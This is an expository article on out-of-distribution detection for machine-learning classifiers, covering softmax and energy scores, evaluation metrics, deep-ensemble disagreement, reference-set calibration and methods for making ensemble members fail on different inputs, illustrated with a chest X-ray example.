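# Out-of-distribution detection with redundant classifiers and anomaly scores measured against a reference

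## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what are the parts of a combined detector?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a deployed model receives an input unlike its training data. It matters most for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, because they return one of those classes for any input of the right format. A detector runs beside the classifier and determines whether its answer is reliable enough to use. A combined detector uses several classifiers that do the same task, one or more numerical measures of how unusual the input looks, and a stored set of normal examples for comparison.

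Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a neural network to tell cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) from pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays, and then gave it X-rays of patients with fractures. The network was right 88.8% of the time on the two conditions from training, but it cannot be right about a fracture because it has no output for any other condition. Its last step, the softmax function, turns one raw score per class (a logit) into probabilities that sum to one, and the most probable class becomes the answer. With two classes, one of them always gets at least 50%. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, make the same argument about a classifier of cats and dogs. If the picture contains neither animal, the predicted probabilities are false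 whatever their values.

A different output layer changes the error but does not remove it. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained models that score each disease separately, so all the scores can be low at once. When an X-ray showed only a disease missing from training, these models tended to report "no disease". The average loss in performance over the whole test set was small, but a false all-clear can delay a patient's treatment.

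Both designs rest on the closed-world assumption that every future input will belong to a class from training. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on photographs of diseased apple leaves, describes deployed deep-learning systems as still largely dependent on this assumption. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition task that breaks the assumption by testing chest X-ray models on six findings, including goitre and scoliosis, that the organisers had excluded from training.

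### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution, or normal, input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. The distribution covers both the inputs X and their classes Y. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways it can change. Semantic shift changes the classes, as when a classifier with no class for fractures receives an image of one. Covariate shift keeps the same classes but changes how they look, as when a pneumothorax image comes from a new scanner. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) give examples from driving in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*. A kangaroo is a new class for a model trained on streets with only cars and pedestrians, while a car in unfamiliar weather is a known class under new conditions. They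 also list unusual individual objects, such as a car with a large bullbar.

How a system should respond depends on the kind of shift. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) defines OOD inputs as those whose labels do not overlap with the training classes, so every prediction on them is invalid. Under covariate shift, a correct label still exists, and developers usually want the classifier to predict it. However, Yang and colleagues accept that a high-risk application may refuse any input that departs from its training data. In medicine, this could mean rejecting an image of a known disease because it came from a new scanner. So someone has to decide what counts as "normal" before choosing a detector. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as independent axes,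 so an input can undergo both at once.

OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from normal ones. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite, uses "near-OOD" for data that differ from the normal set only in their classes and "far-OOD" for data that obviously differ in style as well. If the normal set is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because it has the same kind of photograph in other classes, while handwritten digits are far-OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) keeps each near-OOD group close to the normal data by including a dataset from the same source.

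For the chest classifier, a fracture is a near out-of-distribution input and a knee is a far one. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) tested a widely used chest X-ray classifier on images of other body parts and everyday photographs. Without a detector, the classifier discarded none of them, even though such far inputs might seem easy to reject.

Misclassifying a normal input is a separate problem. Berger and colleagues' network got about 11% of its cardiomegaly and pneumothorax images wrong, but each of those images belonged to one of the two classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) distinguish predicting whether a classifier will err on an example from detecting whether the example comes from a different distribution. Their digit classifier gave its chosen class an average probability of 86%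 on digits that it got wrong and 89% on inputs from outside the digit dataset. A low probability may therefore come from a hard pneumothorax image or a fracture image, and a reviewer can't tell which from the probability alone.

### The decision rule and its error rates

Most detectors reduce to one rule. Compute an anomaly score U(x), a number that rises as the input x looks less like normal data, and compare it with a threshold t:

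- if U(x) ≥ t, flag x as OOD;
- if U(x) < t, accept x as normal.

Two rates describe how well the rule works at a given threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Suppose a hospital tries a detector on 20 normal X-rays and 5 that show fractures. Eighteen of the normal images score 0.20 or less, one scores 0.40 and one scores 0.60. The fracture images score 0.30, 0.35, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90.

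| Threshold t | Normal images flagged | False-alarm rate | Fractures flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.70 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fractures. FPR95 measures this trade-off at one threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Here that threshold is 0.50, and the detector accepts two of five fractures, so FPR95 is 40%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which can be confusing because benchmark papers usually treat normal as the positive class. A false positive in FPR95 is therefore a missed OOD input, not a false alarm.

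AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, the fracture scores higher than the normal image in 96 of 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. Despite this high AUROC, the detector misses 40% of fractures at a 5% false-alarm rate.

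Neither figure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. With 1,000 normal X-rays and 10 fractures, the threshold of 0.50 produces about 50 false alarms and 6 correct flags. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size.

### The maximum-softmax baseline

Modern work on the problem started from a very simple score. Hendrycks and Gimpel, whom *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits with coining "out-of-distribution detection", used the probability of the predicted class, the maximum softmax probability. Turned round so that higher means more unusual, the score is

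U(x) = 1 − max<sub>k</sub> p(k | x),

where p(k | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. It needs no retraining and no OOD examples. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 at separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, and 0.85 at separating handwritten digits from letters in printed typefaces. It did much worse where the unfamiliar data were close to the training data: for a part-of-speech tagger that had learned from newswire, weblog text gave only 0.61.

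The chest X-rays are also hard. Berger and colleagues measured 0.678 for the baseline on the fractures. The baseline fell to 0.458 in a second setting, where the classifier was for lung opacity and pleural effusion and the unfamiliar classes were fractures and pneumonia. That is below chance, so an unfamiliar image was slightly more likely than a normal one to receive the more confident prediction.

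The arithmetic of softmax explains part of this. Each probability is the exponential of one logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so small differences between logits become large differences in probability. The probabilities depend only on those differences. For example, logits of 10 and 6 give the first class 98%, and so do logits of −6 and −10. Softmax therefore discards any information about the input that the overall level of the logits might have carried. Training does not restore it, because the usual objective rewards telling the known classes apart and never penalises confidence on anything else.

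When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their digit classifier, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Real digits tended to score even higher, so the score still separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. Without the scores of normal inputs for comparison, 91% would look like recognition, and this is the basic argument for keeping a reference.

Measuring anomaly scores against a reference does not solve every problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors test whether an input produces unconfident predictions or atypical internal features, not whether it came from another distribution. If a network has learned features that do not separate fractures from pneumothorax, a fracture's features can fall among those of the in-distribution examples, and no threshold on those features will detect it. This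 argument seems right as far as it goes, and it applies to most of the scores a combined detector would use. It is also a reason to use scores that measure different things.

### One input through a combined detector

In an invented example, a combined detector receives an X-ray of a fracture. Its five classifiers, trained separately on cardiomegaly and pneumothorax, give pneumothorax probabilities of 95%, 60%, 55%, 55% and 45%. A user with only the first classifier would see a confident diagnosis. The average of the five is a more cautious 62%, and the spread among them may itself be a warning. Whether redundancy helps depends on the task. In Berger and colleagues' tests, averaging several networks raised the AUROC of the softmax score from 0.678 to 0.704 in the fracture setting, but lowered it from 0.458 to 0.445 in the other setting.

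The system next computes its anomaly scores. One comes from the averaged output and equals 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. A second can come from inside the network, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the image's internal features lie from the average of the nearest class, scaled by how much normal images vary.

There is good evidence that neither kind of score is enough alone. Distances in feature space seem to detect the knee but miss the fracture. In the knee study, a Mahalanobis detector averaged an AUROC of 0.982 across three radiograph collections, but on Berger and colleagues' fractures the same kind of score reached only 0.580, well below plain softmax. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) also found softmax ahead of feature-based scores in a newer test. Its model classified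 pneumonia, COVID-19 and healthy controls, and was tested on 8,500 X-rays with five other findings. These came from the same collection as the controls, so that differences in image style would not reveal them. Feature-based scores reached between 0.590 and 0.650, softmax confidence 0.711 to 0.722, and the paper's own calibrated uncertainty score 0.745.

A score of 0.38 is hard to interpret until the system compares it with a reference set, the stored examples that define "normal". Suppose the hospital has run 1,000 normal X-rays, kept out of training, through the same five classifiers. Only 30 of them score 0.38 or more, so the fracture is in the most unusual 3% by this measure. It is unremarkable by feature distance, because 300 of the 1,000 lie at least as far out. Ranking against the reference puts two scores with different units on one scale. Such ranks are the basis of the conformal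 p-value, a formal measure of how unusual a score is. A reference can also include a model fitted to normal outputs. Diers and Pigorsch fit an isolation forest, an algorithm that measures how few random splits it takes to separate a point from the rest, to a classifier's predictions on validation data and apply it to new predictions.

The system now has 3% from one score and 30% from the other, and a combination rule, such as an average or a statistical test, merges them into a single U(x). Without this rule, each score would need its own threshold and would add its own false alarms. The hospital can then run the 1,000 reference images through the whole procedure and choose the threshold t that flags 5% of them. This sets the false-alarm rate at 5% for as long as the reference images resemble the incoming ones. As Xia and Bouganis note, nobody knows the distribution of OOD inputs before deployment,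 so the hospital cannot calculate in advance how many fractures it will miss.

The last part is a response. Diers and Pigorsch stress that a working system must make a binary decision, because a score alone doesn't help the user. If the combined score reaches the threshold, the hospital can withhold the automatic diagnosis and send the image to a radiologist, which is the deferral to an expert that Shi and colleagues have in mind. For a self-driving car, Yang and colleagues describe an alert and a handover to the driver. The response determines how disruptive a false alarm is, so the choice of t should take it into account. A radiology department may be able to handle 50 needless reviews a week, but a driver who had to take the wheel that often would probably switch the system off.

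## Does disagreement among classifiers show that an input is unfamiliar?

In the invented X-ray example, five classifiers gave pneumothorax probabilities between 45% and 95%, a spread that looked like a warning. Such a group is usually a deep ensemble. A developer trains the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, and then averages the predicted probabilities. This reliably improves the classifier itself. In the experiment by Xia and Bouganis, five networks misclassified 19.0% of normal test images on average, while their averaged prediction misclassified 16.3%.

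Disagreement could be a sign of unfamiliarity because training pushes every classifier towards the same answers on the training data, so the classifiers should agree on similar inputs. Training doesn't fix their answers for a fracture, so the random differences between them should make them disagree. Researchers have tended to demonstrate this on toy data with only a few dimensions, as Xia and Bouganis point out, and it is much less clear that it holds for photographs.

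### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty in two

The standard measure of disagreement comes from entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H[p] = −Σ<sub>k</sub> p(k) log p(k).

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats.

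Let p<sub>m</sub> be the prediction of member m, and let p̄ be the average over all M members. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one member's prediction lies from the average:

KL(p<sub>m</sub> ‖ p̄) = Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>m</sub>(k) log p<sub>m</sub>(k) − Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>m</sub>(k) log p̄(k).

Now average both sides over the members. The first term on the right becomes minus the average member entropy. In the second term, the average of p<sub>m</sub>(k) is p̄(k), so the term becomes the entropy of the averaged prediction. Rearranging gives

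H[p̄] = (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> H[p<sub>m</sub>] + (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> KL(p<sub>m</sub> ‖ p̄).

The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the members' predictions plus a disagreement term. This term is the mutual information between the class and the choice of member, and it is zero only when all members give identical probabilities.

Suppose two ensembles, each with two members, both have an averaged prediction of (0.5, 0.5). A user needs the split to tell them apart, because their averages are identical.

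| Member predictions | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |

The five chest classifiers are much closer to the first row. Their averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.664 nats, of which 0.587 is average member entropy and only 0.077 is disagreement. Four of the five probabilities are near 50%, and the one confident outlier adds little disagreement.

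### The test on ImageNet

Xia and Bouganis ran the main test of this intuition. They trained five copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes. They tested these networks on nine OOD sets, which ranged from closely related objects to colonoscopy frames and random noise.

Besides entropy and disagreement, they measured energy, a score that uses the logits v<sub>k</sub> directly:

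U(x) = −log Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(v<sub>k</sub>).

Unlike softmax, energy depends on the overall level of the logits. The energy is −10.02 for logits of 10 and 6 but 5.98 for logits of −6 and −10, so the second input looks far more unusual.

The table gives FPR95 as a percentage, and lower is better. iNaturalist is a collection of species photographs, and Near-ImageNet-200 contains ImageNet classes that resemble the 200 training classes.

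| Score | Networks | Mean of nine sets | iNaturalist | Near-ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (mutual information) | 5 | 78.84 | 90.05 | 84.18 |
| Entropy of a single network | 1 | 62.12 | 59.22 | 82.33 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 5 | 57.97 | 57.19 | 80.85 |
| Average member entropy | 5 | 57.48 | 52.31 | 80.40 |
| Energy of a single network | 1 | 47.71 | 46.18 | 82.57 |
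| Average energy | 5 | 43.38 | 40.14 | 80.47 |

Disagreement was by far the worst score for detecting OOD images. Scoring images by the disagreement among five networks missed more of them than using the entropy of a single network. Adding disagreement to the average member entropy to get the total also made detection slightly worse. Every score missed more than 80% of the near-OOD images.

The decomposition suggests why disagreement fails to identify unfamiliar inputs. The entropy of the average prediction can't exceed log K, so disagreement can't exceed log K minus the average member entropy. With two classes and an average member entropy of 0.6 nats, disagreement is at most 0.093 nats, however strange the input. Members can disagree strongly only if they are confident of different answers. An unfamiliar image often makes every member unsure, which raises the average entropy and keeps disagreement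 small.

With 200 classes the ceiling is log 200, or 5.3 nats, and is less restrictive, so the argument depends more on Xia and Bouganis's measurements. OOD images with high average entropy did have low disagreement. Among images with the same average entropy, disagreement was about as large on normal images as on OOD ones, except that it was slightly larger on a set of texture photographs.

The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement performed best. Its makers chose images that a trained ResNet classified confidently even though it had no class for them. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each member was therefore confident, so their predictions could conflict. They cite a similar effect in machine translation, where disagreement detects inputs that models confidently copy instead of translating. Disagreement may therefore still help detect confident errors, which entropy misses.

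### Why averaging helps even when disagreement does not

Ensembles detect OOD inputs better than single networks, even though disagreement among their members is a poor signal. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each member as a separate OOD detector. The detectors make different errors, so averaging their scores cancels some of them, just as averaging predictions cancels some classification errors.

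They support this with Jensen's inequality. Suppose that a linear rescaling turns each member's anomaly score into a probability q<sub>m</sub> for the correct verdict on an input, whether normal or OOD. Averaging the scores is then the same as averaging these probabilities. The usual penalty for a probabilistic verdict is −log q, which is a convex function, so

−log((1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> q<sub>m</sub>) ≤ (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> (−log q<sub>m</sub>).

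The averaged detector's penalty is never larger than the average of its members' penalties. For example, suppose two members give a fracture probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being OOD. Their penalties are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. The averaged probability is 0.6, which has a penalty of 0.511. If both members had given 0.6, averaging would have gained nothing, so the benefit depends on differences between members. However, the members differ in their errors across many inputs, and their disagreement on one input need not show whether that input is OOD.

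The guarantee compares the ensemble only with its average member, so the best member may still do better. It also applies only to the logarithmic penalty, not to FPR95 or AUROC. Averaging can't remove an error that all members share, which may be why averaging made Berger and colleagues' detector slightly worse in the chest X-ray setting where the softmax score was already below chance.

If this explanation is right, averaging should improve other scores too. The energy results are consistent with this, as averaging over five networks reduced the mean FPR95 from 47.71% to 43.38%.

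### What disagreement measures instead

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, had already found a similar pattern under covariate shift. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on images of the same classes from other sources or with added blur and fog. They measured disagreement by the variance of the members' probabilities. If uncertainty is measured by 1 − Σ<sub>k</sub> p(k)², the total is the members' average uncertainty plus their disagreement, as in the decomposition for entropy. For the two members that confidently contradict each other, the total of 0.5 splits into 0.095 of average member uncertainty and 0.405 of disagreement.

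Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, as expected. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the gap almost disappeared. The remaining differences were a few percentage points, statistically insignificant, or both. Individual members were more uncertain on the shifted images, and disagreement rose with that uncertainty, so a single network's output would already have shown most of the change.

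They also identify disagreement as a measure of how much averaging is expected to improve the prediction. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the members' average Brier score exceeds the ensemble's by exactly the variance. If the first class is correct in the example above, the members score 0.005 and 1.805, an average of 0.905, while the averaged prediction scores 0.5. The difference, 0.405, equals the disagreement.

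A larger single network brings much the same improvement as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared four copies of a small network with one wider network that had the same overall Brier score. The two improvements over a single small network had an image-by-image correlation of 0.81 on normal data and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. High disagreement seems to mark inputs on which a more capable model would do better, and many of those are difficult but normal.

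This evidence has two limits. First, Abe and colleagues' test images all belonged to known classes, so they did not test a new class, such as the fracture. Xia and Bouganis found the same pattern with new classes, which makes both results more convincing. Second, Abe and colleagues studied only neural networks and say that their conclusions may not apply to random forests or boosted decision trees, which are common choices for tabular data.

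### The case for disagreement

Many researchers still prefer disagreement because it is supposed to separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, such as an X-ray too blurred to diagnose. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data would reduce it. The Bayesian interpretation treats the ensemble members as samples from the range of models that fit the training data. Under this interpretation, the members' average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information, which measures their disagreement, represents epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as the expected reduction in uncertainty from observing new data. By this reasoning, mutual information should rise for a fracture but not for a blurred pneumothorax.

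One difficulty is that OOD inputs do not all affect a classifier in the same way. *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) shows on a toy dataset that some lie far from all the training data, while others lie between known classes and produce high entropy. A fracture that lies between known classes would look like a blurred image.

Researchers also disagree about whether the members of a deep ensemble are a fair sample of the possible models. In Abe and colleagues' calculations, exact Bayesian inference gave higher variance on OOD data after they controlled for noise in the observations, but deep ensembles did not. Abe and colleagues therefore advise against treating the members as true samples. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* adds that the members differ only through randomness in training. The five chest classifiers share one set of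 images, so they all lack whatever is missing from it. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues instead that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging, provided that the data also determine the prior. Even if that is right, the models being averaged may still agree on a fracture.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) provide the strongest recent experimental support in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. They trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and compared three measures of disagreement on three OOD sets. Mutual information reached AUROCs of 0.856 to 0.872, slightly ahead of a variance measure at 0.846 to 0.868. A third measure, which counts only disagreement about the most probable class, reached 0.758 to 0.776.

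This last result matters for vote counting. In the chest example, four of five classifiers choose pneumothorax, including one at 95% and one at 60%. Counting votes ignores the gap between these two, although that gap is most of what makes the case look odd.

Hofman and colleagues did not include energy or average member entropy in this comparison, so it shows which measure of disagreement is best but not whether to use disagreement at all. They also warn that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift.

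Two papers from 2026 compared disagreement with other scores and found that disagreement did better. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) used hospital records, with intensive-care patients as normal data and newborns as OOD. For an ensemble of five, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.752, against 0.701 for the maximum softmax probability. These figures come from a single trained ensemble, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to chance. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) used CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD. It found that mutual information was more informative than predictive entropy, and that a deep ensemble's average disagreement was 3.2 times as high on OOD images as on normal ones.

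Such ratios can be misleading, because a few very large values can raise an average without separating the two groups. In the hospital records, the variance measure had the highest ratio of any score, 2.72, but a slightly lower AUROC than mutual information.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a less favourable result for networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Members trained from different random starts converged to nearly the same predictions and continued to agree under covariate shift, even as their errors grew. Developers can't use disagreement as a warning in that situation unless they use a training method that forces the members to differ.

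*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of injected fault. Disagreement among models that predict the lander's next state ranked fourth, with a mean AUROC of 0.720. The best detector compared predictions with the state that actually followed and reached 0.874. A classifier can rarely make this comparison, because the correct label, such as the diagnosis for an X-ray, usually isn't known when the input arrives. The test is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because it used one simulated environment and models that predict motion.

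Disagreement among classifiers carries some information about whether an input is unfamiliar, but the evidence does not support using it as the main score. The favourable results come from tests on small images and one set of tabular records, which often compared it with weak alternatives. In the broadest comparison, which used larger photographs and nine OOD sets, disagreement performed worse than the entropy of a single network's predictions. A sensible design would average a good score over the classifiers and use disagreement as a secondary check for cases where they confidently contradict each other.

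### How many members are worth paying for

Adding ensemble members brings small, diminishing gains. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Its anomaly score was the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions for one input. This gap is related to mutual information but is not the same quantity. The AUROCs below are for a method that builds the credal set from an ordinary deep ensemble.

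| OOD set | 5 members | 10 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.916 |
| ImageNet | 0.879 | 0.886 | 0.890 |

The type of member mattered more than the number of members. An ensemble of Bayesian neural networks improved from 0.843 to 0.907 on SVHN as it grew from 5 to 20 members, but still scored lower than the ordinary ensemble of five.

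The computation required grows almost in proportion to the number of networks in the ensemble. Training one network took 2,136 seconds (about 36 minutes), and training ten took 21,363 seconds (nearly six hours). Producing the test predictions took 1.50 seconds with a single-network method and 11.44 seconds with an ensemble of ten. Because the networks are independent, a developer can train and run them in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

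Some single-network methods compete with large ensembles while using a fraction of the computation. One method, which measures how common an input's internal features are among the training data, scored 0.973 on SVHN and 0.969 on ImageNet, above the ensemble of 20. It did worse on CIFAR-100 (0.873), whose images resemble the normal ones. The two approaches seem to have different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine ensemble scores with distance scores.

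The ImageNet experiment suggests changing the score before training more networks. Replacing entropy with energy in one network reduced the mean FPR95 by 14 percentage points and required no extra training. Training four more networks and averaging their energies reduced it by another 4 points.

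## How can redundant classifiers be made to fail on different inputs?

A second detector helps only on inputs that the first one misses. Suppose two detectors each miss a share p of fractures, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ p(1 − p).

If two detectors each miss 100 of 1,000 fractures, 10 fractures (1%) will be missed by both when their errors are independent, and 55 (5.5%) when their errors correlate at 0.5. If the detectors always fail together, both miss the same 100, so the second detector adds nothing.

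Averaging has a similar limit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies a standard formula to the internal features of M networks. If the features correlate at ρ, averaging reduces the variance of an estimate to a fraction (1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M of its value for one network. Five independent networks reduce it to 20%, but five that correlate at 0.5 reduce it only to 60%. Fifty such networks reach 51%, so a developer who wants a much larger reduction has to lower the correlation.

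### Separate development does not give independent errors

The classic evidence that separately built systems can fail on the same inputs comes from ordinary software. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, on a million test cases. Each program was very reliable, but on 1,255 cases more than one failed, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some inputs were harder to handle, and programmers who had not copied each other made mistakes on the same ones.

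Machine-learning models have more in common than those programs did, because they often share training data as well as a task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some agreement is unavoidable when a question has few wrong options, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across developers. The graph networks that kept agreeing as their errors grew are a 2026 example of correlated errors among classifiers.

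Xu and colleagues measured how similar the members of an image ensemble are. They used a few training images to fit a linear map between two networks' features, taken from just before the output layer. Their index measures how often an image's mapped features matched the same image in the other network, from 0 (no match) to 1 (complete match). Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts scored 0.861. Training each network on a different random 80% of the training set hardly changed the score, but detection got worse because each network had less data. The mean FPR95 over five OOD sets was 50.9% for three such networks, compared with 27.8% for three networks trained on all the data.

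The index compares two networks' features and does not count the cases both miss. But if one network's features are nearly a linear function of the other's, both have probably discarded the same information about a fracture.

### Giving each classifier different classes to reject

To make the classifiers differ, Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, train each one to treat different classes as OOD. They divide the training classes into K groups and train K classifiers, each of which treats a different group as OOD and learns to classify the rest. With 100 classes and five groups, each classifier has 80 classes to recognise and 20 to reject.

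The training loss for each member is

L = classification loss + β · max(0, m + H<sub>in</sub> − H<sub>out</sub>),

where H<sub>in</sub> and H<sub>out</sub> are the average entropies of its predictions on the retained and left-out classes, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty disappears once the left-out images have an average entropy at least m above that of the others. The margin matters because pushing the entropy gap without limit led to overfitting.

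Exactly one member leaves out the group containing a normal image's class, so the other K − 1 should recognise the image, whereas all K should give uncertain predictions for an image from a new class. The anomaly score is the average of the members' uncertainty, computed after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and five members, this method had an FPR95 of 20.5% on resized ImageNet photographs, compared with 44.3% for ODIN, a single-network detector that uses similar rescaling and image alteration. Classification accuracy hardly changed. On images of uniform random noise, however, FPR95 was 79.7%, compared with 0.5% for ODIN, so learning to reject some familiar objects evidently doesn't teach a network to reject everything else. Results on noise also varied widely with the random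 choice of groups. For a second type of network, five different divisions of CIFAR-100 gave a mean FPR95 of 48% with a standard deviation of 47 points.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from diversity. Replacing the entropy penalty with an extra "unknown" class raised FPR95 from 23.0% to 84.1% in one test, while using three groups instead of five raised it only to 32.4%. Most of the improvement seems to come from the loss. The method also needs enough classes to leave some out. In a chest classifier with two conditions, each member would have only one to recognise.

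### Forcing disagreement on an unlabelled batch

Other methods use unlabelled data that contain some unfamiliar inputs, such as all the X-rays a hospital took last week, when nobody has marked which ones show a new condition. Maximum classifier discrepancy, which Yu and Aizawa introduced in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019), trains two classifiers together. Both must classify the labelled data correctly, but on the unlabelled data one is pushed towards high entropy and the other towards low entropy. This should have less effect on familiar images, because both classifiers must still classify similar labelled images correctly.

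Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, found that the two classifiers still disagreed too little on new classes. Their own method creates disagreement through deliberately arbitrary labels:

1. Start every member from a classifier already trained on the labelled data.
2. Choose a different known class for each member, and give that label to every image in the unlabelled batch.
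3. Fine-tune each member on the correctly labelled data and its own version of the batch.
4. Stop when accuracy on separate normal validation images is highest.

For the chest classifier, one member would be trained to label every image in the batch "cardiomegaly" and another to label every image "pneumothorax". The first member is slow to learn the false label on a real pneumothorax image, because that image resembles many correctly labelled ones in the training data. It learns the false label on a fracture quickly, because no labelled image contradicts it. If training stops once both members have learned their fracture labels but before the first learns to mislabel pneumothorax, both still recognise pneumothorax but give different answers for the fracture.

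Țifrea and colleagues prove that such a stopping point exists for a two-layer network when the data form well-separated clusters of similar size. In one of their experiments with deeper networks, validation accuracy began to fall after seven passes through the data, as the members started to learn the false labels on normal images.

The anomaly score is the average distance between pairs of predictions:

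U(x) = average over pairs (i, j) of ½ Σ<sub>k</sub> |p<sub>i</sub>(k) − p<sub>j</sub>(k)|.

It is 0 when all members give identical probabilities and 1 when every pair is certain of different classes.

Țifrea and colleagues tested the method by treating half of a dataset's classes as normal and the other half as new. The table gives AUROCs for an ordinary ensemble of five classifiers, maximum classifier discrepancy with two, and their own ensemble of three.

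| Data | Ordinary ensemble | Maximum classifier discrepancy | Arbitrary labels with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Maximum classifier discrepancy performed worst even though its settings were tuned on the OOD data used for testing. These scores come from a competing paper, so they may understate the method's performance.

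On CIFAR-10, at a threshold that detects 95% of the new-class images, the ensemble with arbitrary labels still wrongly flags 43% of normal ones, compared with 61% for the ordinary ensemble. On a medical benchmark, the method's average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best alternative. But its AUROC was only 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when the normal and unfamiliar X-rays came from the same NIH collection, a failure that matters for the chest example.

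### How much disagreement is too much

An ensemble trained to disagree also needs a score that uses the disagreement. Țifrea and colleagues compared the pairwise distance between members' predictions with the entropy of the averaged prediction across six pairs of datasets. For ordinary ensembles the choice made little difference, with average AUROCs of 0.86 for distance and 0.87 for entropy. For ensembles trained with arbitrary labels, distance scored 0.94 and entropy 0.77.

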